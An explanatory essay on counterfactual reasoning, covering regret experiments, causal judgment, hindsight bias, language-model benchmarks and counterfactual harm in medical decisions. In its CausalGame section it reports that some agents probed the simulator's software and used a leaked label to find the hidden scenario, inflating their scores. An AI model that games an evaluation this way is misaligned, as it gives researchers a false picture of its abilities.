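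Investors also respond to gains they missed. In *Neural signature of fictive learning signals in a sequential investment task* (Terry Lohrenz and colleagues, 2007), 54 people repeatedly decided how much of their money to put into a market. Someone who invests 60% of their money before the price rises by 10% gains 6% of their total and misses out on another 4%. These missed gains strongly predicted how people changed their next investment, and correlated with activity in brain regions that respond to dopamine. *Smokers' brains compute, but ignore, a fictive error signal* (Chiu, Lohrenz and Montague, 2008) found that smokers' brains register the same missed gains, but that these don't guide their next choice.

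In all these games, people could see what the alternative would have paid or work it out from the price. They didn't have to infer a hidden factor, such as the unseen current in the boat example. The experiments show that people use information about the results of choices they didn't make, but not how well they can estimate those results themselves.

Regret can also carry over to a situation where it doesn't help. *Once bitten, twice shy* describes a card game in which the best strategy is to stop after five cards. Most people stopped after about six. People who had just experienced regret in a different task turned over more cards, and 56% of them lost the game by turning over eight.

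### Rats that look back

Steiner and Redish (2014), in *Behavioral and neurophysiological correlates of regret in rat decision-making*, looked for signs of regret in four rats over 47 sessions. Each rat had an hour to collect food from four feeders around a ring, each with its own flavour. When the rat reached a feeder, the pitch of a tone indicated how long it would have to wait for food, from 1 second to 30 or 45. The rat could wait or move on. The researchers estimated the longest wait it would usually accept for each flavour from its choices. They classed offers with shorter waits as good and those with longer waits as poor.

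They then compared three sequences of events:

| Sequence | First offer | What the rat did | Next offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible regret | Good | Skipped it | Poor |
| Same offers | Good | Waited for the food | Poor |
| Same actions | Poor | Skipped it | Poor |

The rat had made a mistake by its own usual standards only in the first sequence. When it reached the poor offer, it tended to pause and look back towards the feeder it had skipped, which it did not do in the other two sequences. Neurons in its orbitofrontal cortex and ventral striatum, a region involved in evaluating rewards, fired in a pattern similar to the one seen when the rat arrived at that feeder. The rats were also more likely to wait for the poor offer, and then spent about 15 seconds eating instead of the usual 25.

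Steiner and Redish describe this as "something akin to human regret", but there are simpler explanations. A rat that skipped the first offer had gone longer without food than one that accepted it, so it may have been hungrier. The third sequence controls for this, but the difference in willingness to wait was statistically weaker there (p = 0.06, compared with p = 0.01 for the second). The look back could also mean only that the rat remembered a good offer it hadn't collected, which it could do without thinking about what would have happened if it had waited. The other two sequences don't rule this out, because in the second the rat had already eaten the food, and in the third there was no good offer to remember.

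People behaved differently from the rats in a virtual version of the task, where the rewards were films or sweets. According to *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation*, people who had skipped a good offer were less likely to accept the poor one that followed, and less likely to pause. The rats' behaviour is therefore not a reliable sign of regret in other species or tasks.

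The rats made too few mistakes to show whether they learned from them. Sweis, Thomas and Redish (2018), in *Mice learn to avoid regret*, trained 31 mice for 70 days on a version of the task where a mouse heard the offer, chose whether to enter a waiting area, and could still give up partway through the wait. When long waits became common, the mice at first accepted most offers and abandoned many of them. By about day 32 they were getting as much food as before. After that, they deliberated more before entering and abandoned fewer waits, although this brought them no more food per minute.

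Sweis and colleagues conclude that the mice were learning to avoid regret for its own sake. The experiment shows that the mice were learning something other than how to get food faster. But they could have learned to avoid waits they would later abandon because waiting for nothing is unpleasant or tiring, without thinking about a better choice they could have made.

### Simulating what would have happened

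Regret concerns one's own choices, but people also use counterfactuals to explain events they only watch. Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues showed people clips in which ball A hits ball B, which then rolls through a gate, and asked whether A caused B to go through. Their counterfactual simulation model assumes that people imagine where B would have gone without A, using something like the physics engine of a video game. Because the simulation is noisy, the model predicts both whether people will agree that A was the cause and how strongly. *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments about social agents* (Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, 2022) reports that these predictions closely match people's answers. Eye-tracking also suggests that people run such simulations spontaneously while judging causes.

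Wu and colleagues then extended the model to decisions. In their first experiment, a player had ten steps to reach a star by one of two paths, through doors that opened and closed at random. Three groups of 50 people each saw 18 attempts:

- One group predicted, before each attempt, whether the player would succeed on the path it was about to take.
- Another watched the attempt and judged whether the player would have succeeded on the other path.
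- The third watched and judged whether the player won or lost because of its choice of path.

The third group's judgments correlated with the second group's at 0.96 but with the first group's at only 0.21. The low correlation was to be expected, because the paths always looked equally good at the start and the first group hadn't yet seen the doors move. Still, it shows that people base causal judgments on what happened in the particular case, not only on general expectations.

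It is less clear that they need a simulation to do so. A simple formula using only the result and the doors' final positions reached a correlation of 0.90, with a smaller average error than the second group's judgments. But it had more adjustable parameters and couldn't distinguish a door that opened in time from one that opened too late to make a clear difference.

In a second experiment with another 150 people, a blue agent could help or hinder a red one by moving boxes. A model that simulated what would have happened without the blue agent predicted people's causal judgments with a correlation of 0.84. Adding the blue agent's apparent intention raised the correlation to 0.96. In one case, the blue agent pushed a box into the red agent's way when another box already blocked the goal. The red agent would have failed anyway, so the blue agent's action does not pass the but-for test, but people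 still tended to say that it caused the failure. They may have read "because" as being about blame, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge is possible.

### Judging a decision by its result

Knowing how something turned out makes it hard to recall how uncertain it was. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in "Hindsight ≠ Foresight" (1975). People read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who were told no outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told the British had won gave it 57%. In another experiment, people still gave inflated estimates when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they didn't know the outcome.

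It is correct to infer by abduction that the boat stopped after 1 km because of an adverse current. Hindsight bias would be the further, mistaken belief that the current had been foreseeable at the dock.

Outcome bias is a related error, in which people judge the quality of a decision by its result. In "Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation" (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described a doctor who performs a heart operation that would relieve a patient's pain and extend his life, but kills 8% of patients. Participants rated the decision higher if the patient survived than if he died. In gambling examples, they also rated a person's thinking as worse if the option the person had rejected turned out well. They did this even though those who were asked said outcomes shouldn't count.

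A result can be fair evidence about a decision when the decision-maker knew more than the person judging it. If a ship's pilot who can see the water keeps arriving safely, the pilot is probably reading it well. But the readers in Baron and Hershey's study had the same information as the doctor, so the patient's death gave them no further evidence about whether operating had been a good choice.

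## How well language models reason about counterfactuals

Language models learn from text people wrote, including accident reports, medical histories and regrets about past choices. They can discuss what might have been as fluently as those writers, so their fluency is little evidence of how they reach an answer. A good test has to separate three abilities, which the boat example can illustrate.

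- A model reads that distance equals push plus current, that the current was 0 and that the boat pushed 3. It works out where a push of 5 would have taken the boat.
- A model reads the same equation, but learns only that the boat pushed 3 and stopped after 3 km. It has to infer the current before it can answer.
- A model controls the boat, falls short, and checks whether the push was to blame without anyone asking it to.

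The first task needs only forward calculation, although the question sounds like a hindsight counterfactual. The second adds abduction, and the third adds noticing that the question is worth asking. If a test mixes the three tasks, we can't tell from the score which ability a model lacks. A model may also answer correctly without any of these abilities if it saw the question or its pattern in training.

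### Early tests and the causal parrots

In 2023 Zhijing Jin and colleagues released CLadder, a program that generates yes-or-no causal questions from formal models and computes the answers. The questions cover all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that each question includes the causal links and numbers needed to answer it, so CLadder mainly tests the first ability. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) reports that early models scored slightly above chance. Jin and colleagues concluded that language models "may still be far from reasoning reliably about causality".

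Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues changed the rules of familiar tasks in "Reasoning or Reciting?" (2023). For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary arithmetic but 100 in base 9, where each column carries at nine. GPT-4 did worse under the unfamiliar rules, which suggests that it relied partly on memorized patterns. But Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues note in *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) that these tasks have no hidden factor to infer. Changing the base is an intervention, so the test can detect recitation but not a failure to infer hidden factors (abduction).

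In "Causal Parrots" (2023), Matej Zečević and colleagues gave a general reason to doubt that language models reason causally. Their argument has three premises:

1. A language model learns from text without intervening in anything.
2. Passive data do not, in general, determine the answers to questions about interventions or counterfactuals.
3. Text contains sentences that state causal facts, and a model can learn which of these sentences go with which questions.

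Zečević and colleagues conjecture that the third premise explains the models' successes. A model that has often read that pushing harder takes a boat further can repeat this without working anything out. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) summarizes their conjecture as the claim that models recite correlations between causal facts instead of performing inference.

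One reply is that text is not passive data in the sense the second premise requires, because it includes reports of experiments, in which somebody intervened, as well as equations and judgments made in hindsight. The causal hierarchy theorem's limits on what anyone can learn by watching the boat don't apply to reading its equation.

This reply shows that a language model could learn to reason causally, but not that any model has. Hindsight judgments are also weaker evidence than trial reports, because nobody observed the alternative outcome. A model that learns from them may learn people's outcome bias as well as their good judgment.

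The dispute is therefore about whether models can apply a mechanism to a case they have not seen. Early results from Corr2Cause, a 2023 benchmark, supported the sceptics. Seventeen models scored close to chance at inferring causes from statements of correlation. Models trained on the task did well until the researchers renamed the variables or paraphrased the questions.

### Why a high score on CLadder is weak evidence

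Current reasoning models regularly score above 90% on CLadder. Clarke and colleagues, whose tests included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found that much simpler methods score nearly as high.

Many of the questions give the probability of an outcome without an action and then with it, and ask whether the action would make the outcome more likely. Comparing the first two numbers gives the right answer almost every time, even when the question contains five others. This shortcut would fail on the pilots' logs, where the unseen current is a confounder, and a test of causal reasoning needs many such cases.

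Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, on superficial features of the questions, and it averaged 87%. They also trained four small language models whose earlier training data probably didn't include CLadder. All four scored between 52% and 64% at first, above 80% after training on 2,000 examples, and above 94% after 16,000.

The questions in these experiments were newly generated, so models could not have answered them just by memorizing old answers, but memorizing the patterns would have been enough. Models may have seen those patterns in training, because CLadder's data have been public since 2023. New questions from an old generator therefore only partly protect against contamination.

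In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues removed the background conditions and the description of the causal links. The scores of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Clarke and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the models learned CLadder's patterns in training. That is plausible, but a capable model could also compare two probabilities without having seen the benchmark. The result shows that a model can score well without using the causal links, but it does not show whether the model could use them if it had to.

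### When the question supplies every link

The CounterBench benchmark (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) has about 1,200 questions about chains of invented events. In a simple question, X causes V1, V1 causes V2, and so on up to Y, and the model must decide whether Y would occur without X. The expected answer is no, because removing X stops every later event. This relies on the unstated assumption that nothing else can cause Y.

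In the original CounterBench tests, GPT-4o scored 52.8% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 51.9%, where guessing gives 50%. Several models gave the same answer to every question in a category. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models on CounterBench and found scores between 77% and 86%, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro the highest.

Clarke and colleagues, however, report that models with high CLadder scores do no better than chance on CounterBench. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless the models, prompts or selection of questions differed, so it is unclear from either one how well current models handle this format.

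Vashishtha and colleagues point out that CounterBench gives a model full information, so the model can change the input and calculate forwards. Even a perfect score would therefore be weak evidence that a model can reason in hindsight.

### When the model must infer what happened

To test abduction, Vashishtha and colleagues used short computer programs with a hidden number. One program draws a whole number r between 2 and 8, then combines it with an input x:

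- If x is 15 or less, the program returns r − x.
- If x is more than 15 and r is less than 5, it returns x + r.
- If x is more than 15 and r is 5 or more, it returns r × x.

Suppose an input of 10 returned −4. What would an input of 20 have returned in the same run?

Since r − 10 = −4, r must have been 6. Keeping r at 6 and changing the input to 20 gives 6 × 20 = 120, which is the right answer.

A typical mistake is to assume a convenient value, such as r = 3, and answer 23. This ignores the original run's result of −4, since r = 3 would have returned −7. Another mistake is to answer the forward question, which also ignores the −4, by listing all seven results that a new run might give (22, 23, 24, 100, 120, 140 and 160) or by giving their average, about 84.

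Vashishtha and colleagues paired each question with a version that revealed the hidden number and so required no abduction. They report that strong models of the time, such as OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, were 25–40% less accurate when the number was hidden. The table shows the percentage of hidden-number questions that three models answered exactly right.

| Type of program | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | o4-mini |
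|---|---|---|---|
| Short, with branches | 25.6 | 60.6 | 76.2 |
| Longer, with nested branches | 32.9 | 59.0 | 90.2 |
| Three hidden numbers | 41.7 | 58.8 | 42.3 |
| Loops | 4.4 | 46.9 | 74.4 |

In these tests, o4-mini could often perform abduction when there was only one number to find. The models tested are from 2024 and 2025, so current models may perform differently.

The drop between versions may also make abduction look harder than it is, because some questions have several right answers. Suppose the program above returned only the last digit of its result, and an input of 16 gave 0. Then r could be 4 or 5, since 16 + 4 = 20 and 5 × 16 = 80. For an input of 20, a fully correct answer must list both 4 and 0, whereas there is only one result to calculate when r is revealed.

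Some models certainly skip abduction. In one of the published reasoning traces, a model assumes a value for the hidden number because the problem would otherwise be "too complex to solve". In another, a model tries each possible value until one fits the observed result, which is a slow but valid method of abduction. Vashishtha and colleagues class this as a failure, and their automated judge gave low marks for planning to answers that began this way. A low planning mark therefore doesn't always mean that a model answered the forward question.

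The opposite error is also possible, because a model can sometimes get the right answer without abduction. Vashishtha and colleagues also wrote word problems. In one, catering trays cost $68 each, with a 14% discount and an unknown service fee per tray. Six trays cost $353.88, and the question is what eleven would have cost. Solvers are meant to find the fee, which is 50 cents. But the whole bill is proportional to the number of trays, so multiplying $353.88 by 11/6 gives the correct $648.78 without finding the fee. This shortcut would fail if the bill included a flat delivery charge.

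### Newer models on harder mechanisms

*CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on structural causal models written as computer programs with up to ten variables. It answered 44.7% of questions correctly when the variables had nonsense names and 60.9% when they had medical ones. These figures combine questions about interventions with hindsight counterfactuals, so they don't show whether abduction was the main obstacle.

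The marking was also strict, because a model had to predict every variable in the system correctly to pass a question. If it got each of ten variables right 92% of the time, independently, it would pass only 43% of ten-variable questions. An agent that can run code can instead execute the program under each hidden setting that fits the observation, which is how Astorga and colleagues computed their answer key.

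In practice, agents have to work out a system's rules for themselves. *ReplaySCM* (2026) tested whether models could reconstruct these rules from the results of interventions. Frontier models often identified many of the variables that influence one another, but rarely recovered the complete rules needed to predict new cases. They did much better on related tasks when given a valid causal model, so learning the rules is a separate obstacle from reasoning with them.

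Wang and colleagues tested models with WhatIfBench, a set of 220 questions with no single right answer, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response spelled out its causal steps and covered the points on a list written for that question. The table compares these scores with the same models' accuracy on CounterBench.

| Model | WhatIfBench mark (out of 100) | CounterBench accuracy (%) |
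|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.6 | 83.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.1 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3-Max | 52.3 | 76.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.0 | 80.0 |

The most common fault in weak answers was a missing causal step. Some 14.5% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 30–39% of the other models' also departed from the premise, for instance by bringing back facts that the question had ruled out.

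The ranking looks reliable, since a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, put the six models in the same order. The marks are harder to interpret. The judging instructions were to choose the lower mark when in doubt, and Wang and colleagues give no marks for human answers, so 64.6 could be poor or better than most people would get. A false answer can also get a high mark, because the marks measure how well an answer is explained.

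### Reasoning causally without a prompt

All these tests and the failure-attribution benchmarks explicitly require a counterfactual, but an agent working on a task has to recognize for itself that its evidence may be misleading.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CausalGame*, where an agent designs drones by deciding how much to protect each of seven components. It can send out up to 200 drones in at most ten batches before submitting a final design, which the game tests on 1,000 drones. The agent can inspect damage only on the drones that return.

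In one scenario, bad weather destroys some drones' antennas, and working antennas emit signals that attract enemy fire. Most drones that return therefore have damaged antennas. Strengthening the antenna, an obvious response, makes the drones easier to detect. A better designer asks why the surviving drones have damaged antennas and tests a design with a weak antenna.

Across 14 scenarios and 30 models, the best agent used Claude Opus 4.5, and 68.0% of its drones survived. The best possible designs achieve 78–85% survival, depending on the scenario. Only 5–7% of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning in the agent's written report, and giving models more room to reason did not consistently help.

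The survival gap between the agents' designs and the best designs overstates the agents' failings, because the best designs come from someone who knows the equations. With 20 drones in a batch, a measured survival rate of 70% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so even a careful experimenter could easily choose the second-best design. The written reports are stronger evidence of the agents' failings. Agents that found good designs mostly did so by trial and error, and couldn't explain why the designs worked. Causal reasoning was also the only graded quality that predicted whether a design that did well in exploration would do well in the final trial.

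Some agents looked for a shortcut by probing the simulator's software, and they identified the hidden scenario from a leaked label. This raised survival by an average of 18.5 percentage points in the affected trials until the researchers fixed the leak.

CausalGame tests whether agents allow for hidden causes and missing data when they predict what a design will do. It doesn't test whether an agent that has just lost a drone asks if another design would have saved it, and neither do the other benchmarks here. How often language-model agents use hindsight counterfactuals unprompted is therefore largely unknown.

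### Does training transfer?

Vashishtha and colleagues trained small Qwen models on short programs with hidden numbers, using two methods. One was imitation of a stronger model's written reasoning, and the other was reinforcement learning with a reward only for an exactly correct answer. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers for the 7-billion-parameter version.

| Type of program | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement |
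|---|---|---|---|
| Short, with branches (as in training) | 13.9 | 59.0 | 67.8 |
| Longer, with nested branches | 28.2 | 41.7 | 58.3 |
| Three hidden numbers | 17.9 | 23.3 | 36.3 |
| Loops | 3.3 | 2.1 | 8.1 |

Imitation helped mainly on programs like those in training. Reinforcement helped on all four types and improved performance on word problems, although the training contained only code. The catering example suggests that some of those word problems do not require abduction. The model still failed on most programs with loops, where many of its errors were in the calculation, not the plan. Training another model on the same programs with the numbers revealed would show how much of the improvement came from practice at tracing code.

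Astorga and colleagues found similar transfer with a larger supply of training problems. The score of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 14.7% to 39.2% on new systems with nonsense names, not far below GPT-5.5. On medical systems, which it had not trained on, its score rose from 18.3% to 31.1%, about half of GPT-5.5's. Training on code also helped with systems described in ordinary language, more than training directly on such descriptions did. A 7-billion-parameter model improved by training on causal systems it had written itself.

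Recitation alone can't easily explain these gains, because no text contains the answers to newly invented systems. But the transfer was between puzzles that state their rules, and neither project tested whether the training makes an agent better at investigating its own failures.

In *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve practical decisions by training one model, the Proposer, to suggest changes to a case, such as a missing scan or a different explanation for the same symptoms. A second model, the Solver, whose parameters stay fixed, reads these suggestions and reconsiders its answer. Most of the suggestions are "counterfactual" only in the loose sense, because they test how a conclusion depends on the evidence and do not infer what would have happened to the individual patient.

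In one case, the Solver estimated that a patient with severely acidic blood had an 85% chance of dying. The Proposer prompted it to consider whether the cause might be a reversible metabolic problem instead of continuing shock. The Solver lowered its estimate to 14%, and the patient survived. A single improved estimate could be luck, so Han and colleagues count both the errors that suggestions correct and the right answers that they overturn. They count these directly by running the same Solver on the same case with and without a suggestion.

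The method improved results on clinical prediction, diagnosis, fact-checking and business questions with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. However, Han and colleagues trained separate Proposers for different tasks, so the results don't show that one learned skill carried over to all of them.

In a more direct test of transfer, the Solver received stored suggestions from earlier business cases along with new questions. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 57.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Most of the suggestions supported the original answer and contained numbers specific to the old case, so the Solver could apply little of them to a new one.

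## Harm, and whether a safe decision needs counterfactuals

An agent needs only forward prediction for most choices, such as the boat's choice at the dock. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, argue that an agent that has to avoid harming people must also work out, before acting, whom it would leave worse off than they would otherwise have been.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

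Their main example is a disease that kills half of the people who get no treatment. A doctor can choose between two treatments:

- Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die of the disease.
- Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction that nobody can foresee.

With either treatment, 80% of patients survive (for treatment 1, 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8). But only treatment 2 kills patients who would have lived without it. Richens and colleagues calculate how often this happens using a structural causal model with three independent hidden factors. Half of patients would survive the disease untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Treatment 2 kills the allergic patients, and half of them would have survived untreated, so these avoidable deaths make up 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of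 all patients treated.

| Patients who would | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Live with or without it | 50% | 40% |
| Live only with it | 30% | 40% |
| Die only with it | 0% | 10% |
| Die with or without it | 20% | 10% |

A randomized trial that recorded only who lived could not produce this table. It would show that 50% of untreated patients live and that 20% of treated patients die, so the share who die with the treatment but would have lived without it is between 0 and 20%. The share is 0 if every allergic patient would have died of the disease anyway, and 20% if they would all have survived it. The range is the same for treatment 1, because its survival rate is the same. The 10% comes from assuming that the allergy is independent of a patient's ability to survive the disease.

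### A measure of harm and a penalty for it

Many philosophers hold that an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens and colleagues turn this into a number, which they call counterfactual harm. It requires a utility U, which measures how well off the person is, and a default action d to compare with. If the agent takes action a and the outcome is y, the harm is

h(a, y) = Σ P(Y_d = y* given a, y) × max(0, U(d, y*) − U(a, y))

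The sum runs over the outcomes y* that the default might have produced in the same event. Each outcome counts only if it would have been better for the person, and it counts by how much better. Suppose survival is worth 1, death is worth 0, and the default is no treatment. The harm to a patient who died after treatment 2 is 1/2, because half of the allergic patients would have lived without treatment. The harm to a patient who died after treatment 1 is 0.

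That is a hindsight counterfactual. Averaging it over the possible outcomes gives the expected harm before acting, which is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. Expected benefit is calculated the same way for people who end up better off, and an action's average gain equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. Both treatments have an average gain of 0.3, which is 0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2. An agent that maximizes average utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm for an equal amount of extra benefit.

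To change this, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty from the utility:

V = U − λh

The number λ sets how averse the agent is to causing harm. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 on average and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so any positive λ favours treatment 1. If treatment 2 were the only one available, the agent would use it when λ was below 3, because its score would then be above the 0.5 for no treatment. The threshold is 3 because the agent counts each death it causes as 1 + λ deaths, and treatment 2 prevents four deaths for each one it causes.

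Harm aversion differs from risk aversion, as another of their examples shows. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a safe trade that adds $10 whatever happens, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximizes the expected return multiplies the investment by 20. One that also penalizes variance never makes the safe trade, however large the penalty. With a small penalty it multiplies the investment, and with a larger one it cancels, which costs Alice $20 on average. An assistant that penalizes harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, never cancels. It makes the safe trade if λ, the weight on harm, is about 12 or more, and otherwise multiplies the investment by 20.

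In this example the assistant can see how the stock performed and work out what the untouched investment would have earned, so it doesn't have to guess at a coupling. Patients' alternative outcomes are not visible in this way.

Richens and colleagues also apply the penalty to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a model fitted to clinical trials. The dose with the greatest average effect is 19.3 mg a day, and a λ of 100 lowers it to 17.3 mg. They find that a reduced dose can cut the expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the effect. But with the model's published parameters, the expected harm at 19.3 mg is only about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, compared with an average improvement of about 10 points. This estimate of harm depends on the assumption that a patient's unexplained ups and downs would have been the same at any dose, which the trials can't confirm.

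### What the theorem proves

Richens and colleagues prove that designers cannot replace counterfactuals in every environment by building the right preferences into an ordinary objective, for example by giving deaths after treatment 2 a lower score than deaths after treatment 1. Their proof covers all "factual" objectives, which score only the circumstances, the action and the actual outcome. They call an action strictly harmful if some other option has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. For any factual objective, the environment can change in a way that makes a strictly harmful action one of the objective's top choices, even if the agent retrains after the change.

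The theorem assumes that there is no confounder and that the agent has at least two options besides the default. It also assumes that the best result of any of these actions is better than the worst result of any other. A patient who would rather die treated than live untreated would violate this condition.

The proof relies on the coupling. Suppose treatments A and B each save 80% of patients, and two possible worlds differ only in which patients A kills.

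| | Survival in both worlds | Harm in world 1 | Harm in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 80% | 0 | 20% |
| Treatment B | 80% | 10% | 10% |

Under a factual objective, A has the same average score in both worlds, and so does B. If the objective ranks A higher, it is strictly harmful in world 2; if it ranks B higher, it is strictly harmful in world 1; and if it ranks them equally, it allows the more harmful choice in both. The harm-penalized objective ranks A higher in world 1 and B higher in world 2.

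But the agent can't tell from trial results which world it is in, because A and B give the same results in both. Retraining therefore helps an agent that reasons counterfactually no more than one that doesn't. The harm-penalized objective is safe in both worlds only because the theorem assumes the agent has the true causal model. Richens and colleagues accept that agents in complex settings are unlikely to have this model, and suggest using the largest harm consistent with the data, which guarantees that the agent never underestimates the harm. But that harm is 20% for both of the original treatments, so the agent could not tell them apart, and with a λ above 1.5 it would refuse to give even treatment 1.

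The definition of a strictly harmful action also limits what the theorem shows. An agent that maximizes the patient's expected utility can take such an action only when two options have exactly the same expected utility. If treatment 2 saved 81% of patients, choosing it would not be strictly harmful, although a harm-averse doctor would still object. The theorem also has an exception. An agent rewarded only for taking the default never does harm by this measure, because the measure compares the default with itself. A doctor who never treats anyone therefore does no harm in this sense, even though half the patients die. The exception arises because the proof compares only the options other than the default.

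### Whether a decision-maker should care

The wider argument that safe agents need counterfactuals has three premises:

1. Actions with the same outcome statistics can do different amounts of harm.
2. A safe agent must take this difference into account.
3. Only counterfactual reasoning can reveal it.

The example of the two treatments supports the claim about statistics as long as the statistics record only survival. Better records would weaken the claim, because doctors can often tell an allergic reaction from the disease, and a trial that recorded causes of death would show that only treatment 2 kills through allergy. But the trial wouldn't show how many of the patients killed by the allergy would have survived the disease, so the amount of counterfactual harm would still be unknown.

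In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), Dawid and Senn deny that a decision-maker should care about the difference. They are responding to Judea Pearl and Scott Mueller, who want doctors to consider the probability that a treatment will save a patient and the probability that it will kill one who would have lived. Dawid and Senn call this "dangerously misguided". Part of their case relies on Dawid's doubt that there is a fact about what would have happened to the patient under the treatment not given, but their ethical argument doesn't. They argue that as many patients as possible will recover if doctors give a treatment whenever it raises the chance of recovery, given what they know about the patient. A rule that leads to different decisions will usually do worse.

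Suppose treatment 2 is the only one available, and a doctor counts each death it causes as five deaths. The doctor refuses to use it, so 50 of every 100 patients die instead of 20. This spares 10 patients whom the treatment would have killed, but 40 others die whom it would have saved.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, agree that if policy-makers give such harm extra weight, then in general "more people will die". They add that nobody could check whether the policy had achieved its aim, because nobody can observe which of the patients who died after treatment would have lived without it.

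Sarvet and Stensrud also question whether medical ethics requires the extra weight. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2022) interpreted the principle "first, do no harm" as meaning that killing a patient is worse than failing to save one. Sarvet and Stensrud point out that a doctor saves one life either by withholding a drug from someone it would kill or by giving it to someone it would save. Treating the two differently means treating acts as worse than omissions. In their standard textbook of medical ethics, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress instead ask doctors who face uncertainty to take due care. A doctor can meet that standard by giving a treatment that does as well on average as the accepted one, even if it kills some patients who would otherwise have lived.

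Sarvet and Stensrud therefore offer a second definition, interventionist harm. Under this definition, a doctor harms a patient by giving a treatment with a lower expected utility than the alternative, given the patient's known characteristics. Neither of the two treatments is harmful in this sense compared with no treatment.

These objections are strong when avoiding harm would mean more deaths, but they don't apply when survival rates are equal, as they are for treatments 1 and 2. A patient who cares only about surviving has no reason to prefer either treatment, and whether there is some other reason to choose treatment 1 is a moral question. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1, though they give no data on this. That preference makes sense only if it matters what causes a death as well as how many people die. Many people think the cause does matter,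 but a designer who builds a harm penalty into an agent is taking a side in that debate.

Knowing that an allergy exists is also useful apart from the moral question, because someone could look for a test for it. With a test, doctors could give allergic patients treatment 1 and everyone else treatment 2, which would raise survival in the model to 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.8) = 96%. No penalty for harm could achieve that rate without the test.

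### Whether experiments can find the harm

Mueller and Pearl use an invented drug for a deadly disease to support the claim that only counterfactual reasoning reveals harm. In a randomized trial, 49% of men recover with the drug and 21% without it. The drug therefore lowers the men's death rate from 79% to 51%, a drop of 28 percentage points, so it seems that every man should take it. The trial results alone are consistent with the drug harming nobody.

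They then add records of men who chose for themselves.

| | Recovered | Died |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 49% | 21% |
| Declined it | 21% | 9% |

Applied to both sources of data, Tian and Pearl's bounds show that at least 21% of all men would die with the drug but live without it. The trial shows that at most 21% of men would live without the drug, so the figure is exactly 21%. Mueller and Pearl conclude that a doctor who considers only average effects would miss this harm.

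Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, reply that the comparison is unfair, because only the counterfactual analysis got to use the records. The records also show what the men intended to do, and this can be combined with the trial to find the average effect in each group:

1. When all the men take the drug, 49% recover.
2. The men who would have chosen the drug already account for 49 percentage points, as the records show.
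3. So none of the men who would have declined it recover with it.
4. When no one takes the drug, 21% recover, and the men who would have declined it account for all of them.
5. So none of the men who would have chosen the drug recover without it.

| | Would choose the drug (70% of men) | Would decline it (30% of men) |
|---|---|---|
| Die with the drug | 30% | 100% |
| Die without it | 100% | 30% |
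| Effect of the drug on the death rate | −0.70 | +0.70 |

The average effects now show both the harm and who suffers it. The 21% of men who die because of the drug all belong to the group who would decline it, and they make up 70% of that group. As in the greedy casino, intentions help predict outcomes, but here it is best to follow them. If the men choose for themselves, 70% recover, compared with 49% if they all take the drug.

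This example also shows how harm aversion can lead to more deaths. Dawid and Senn consider a doctor who doesn't know a patient's intention and treats only if the probability of benefit is more than three times the probability of harm. For these men the probabilities are 0.49 and 0.21, so the doctor withholds the drug and 21% recover instead of 49%. The women in the example have identical trial results, but their records imply that the drug never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

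Sarvet and Stensrud prove that the two methods agree in general when the choice is between treating and not treating and the outcome is death or survival. Whenever a counterfactual analysis of such data can show that some harm occurs, so can an analysis of average effects. Within each group, the smallest possible share of people harmed is the increase in the death rate under treatment, or zero if the rate doesn't increase. For the men, weighting these minimums by group size gives (0.7 × 0) + (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.21. The total can exceed zero only if treatment raises the death rate in at least one group, and that group's average effect will show the increase.

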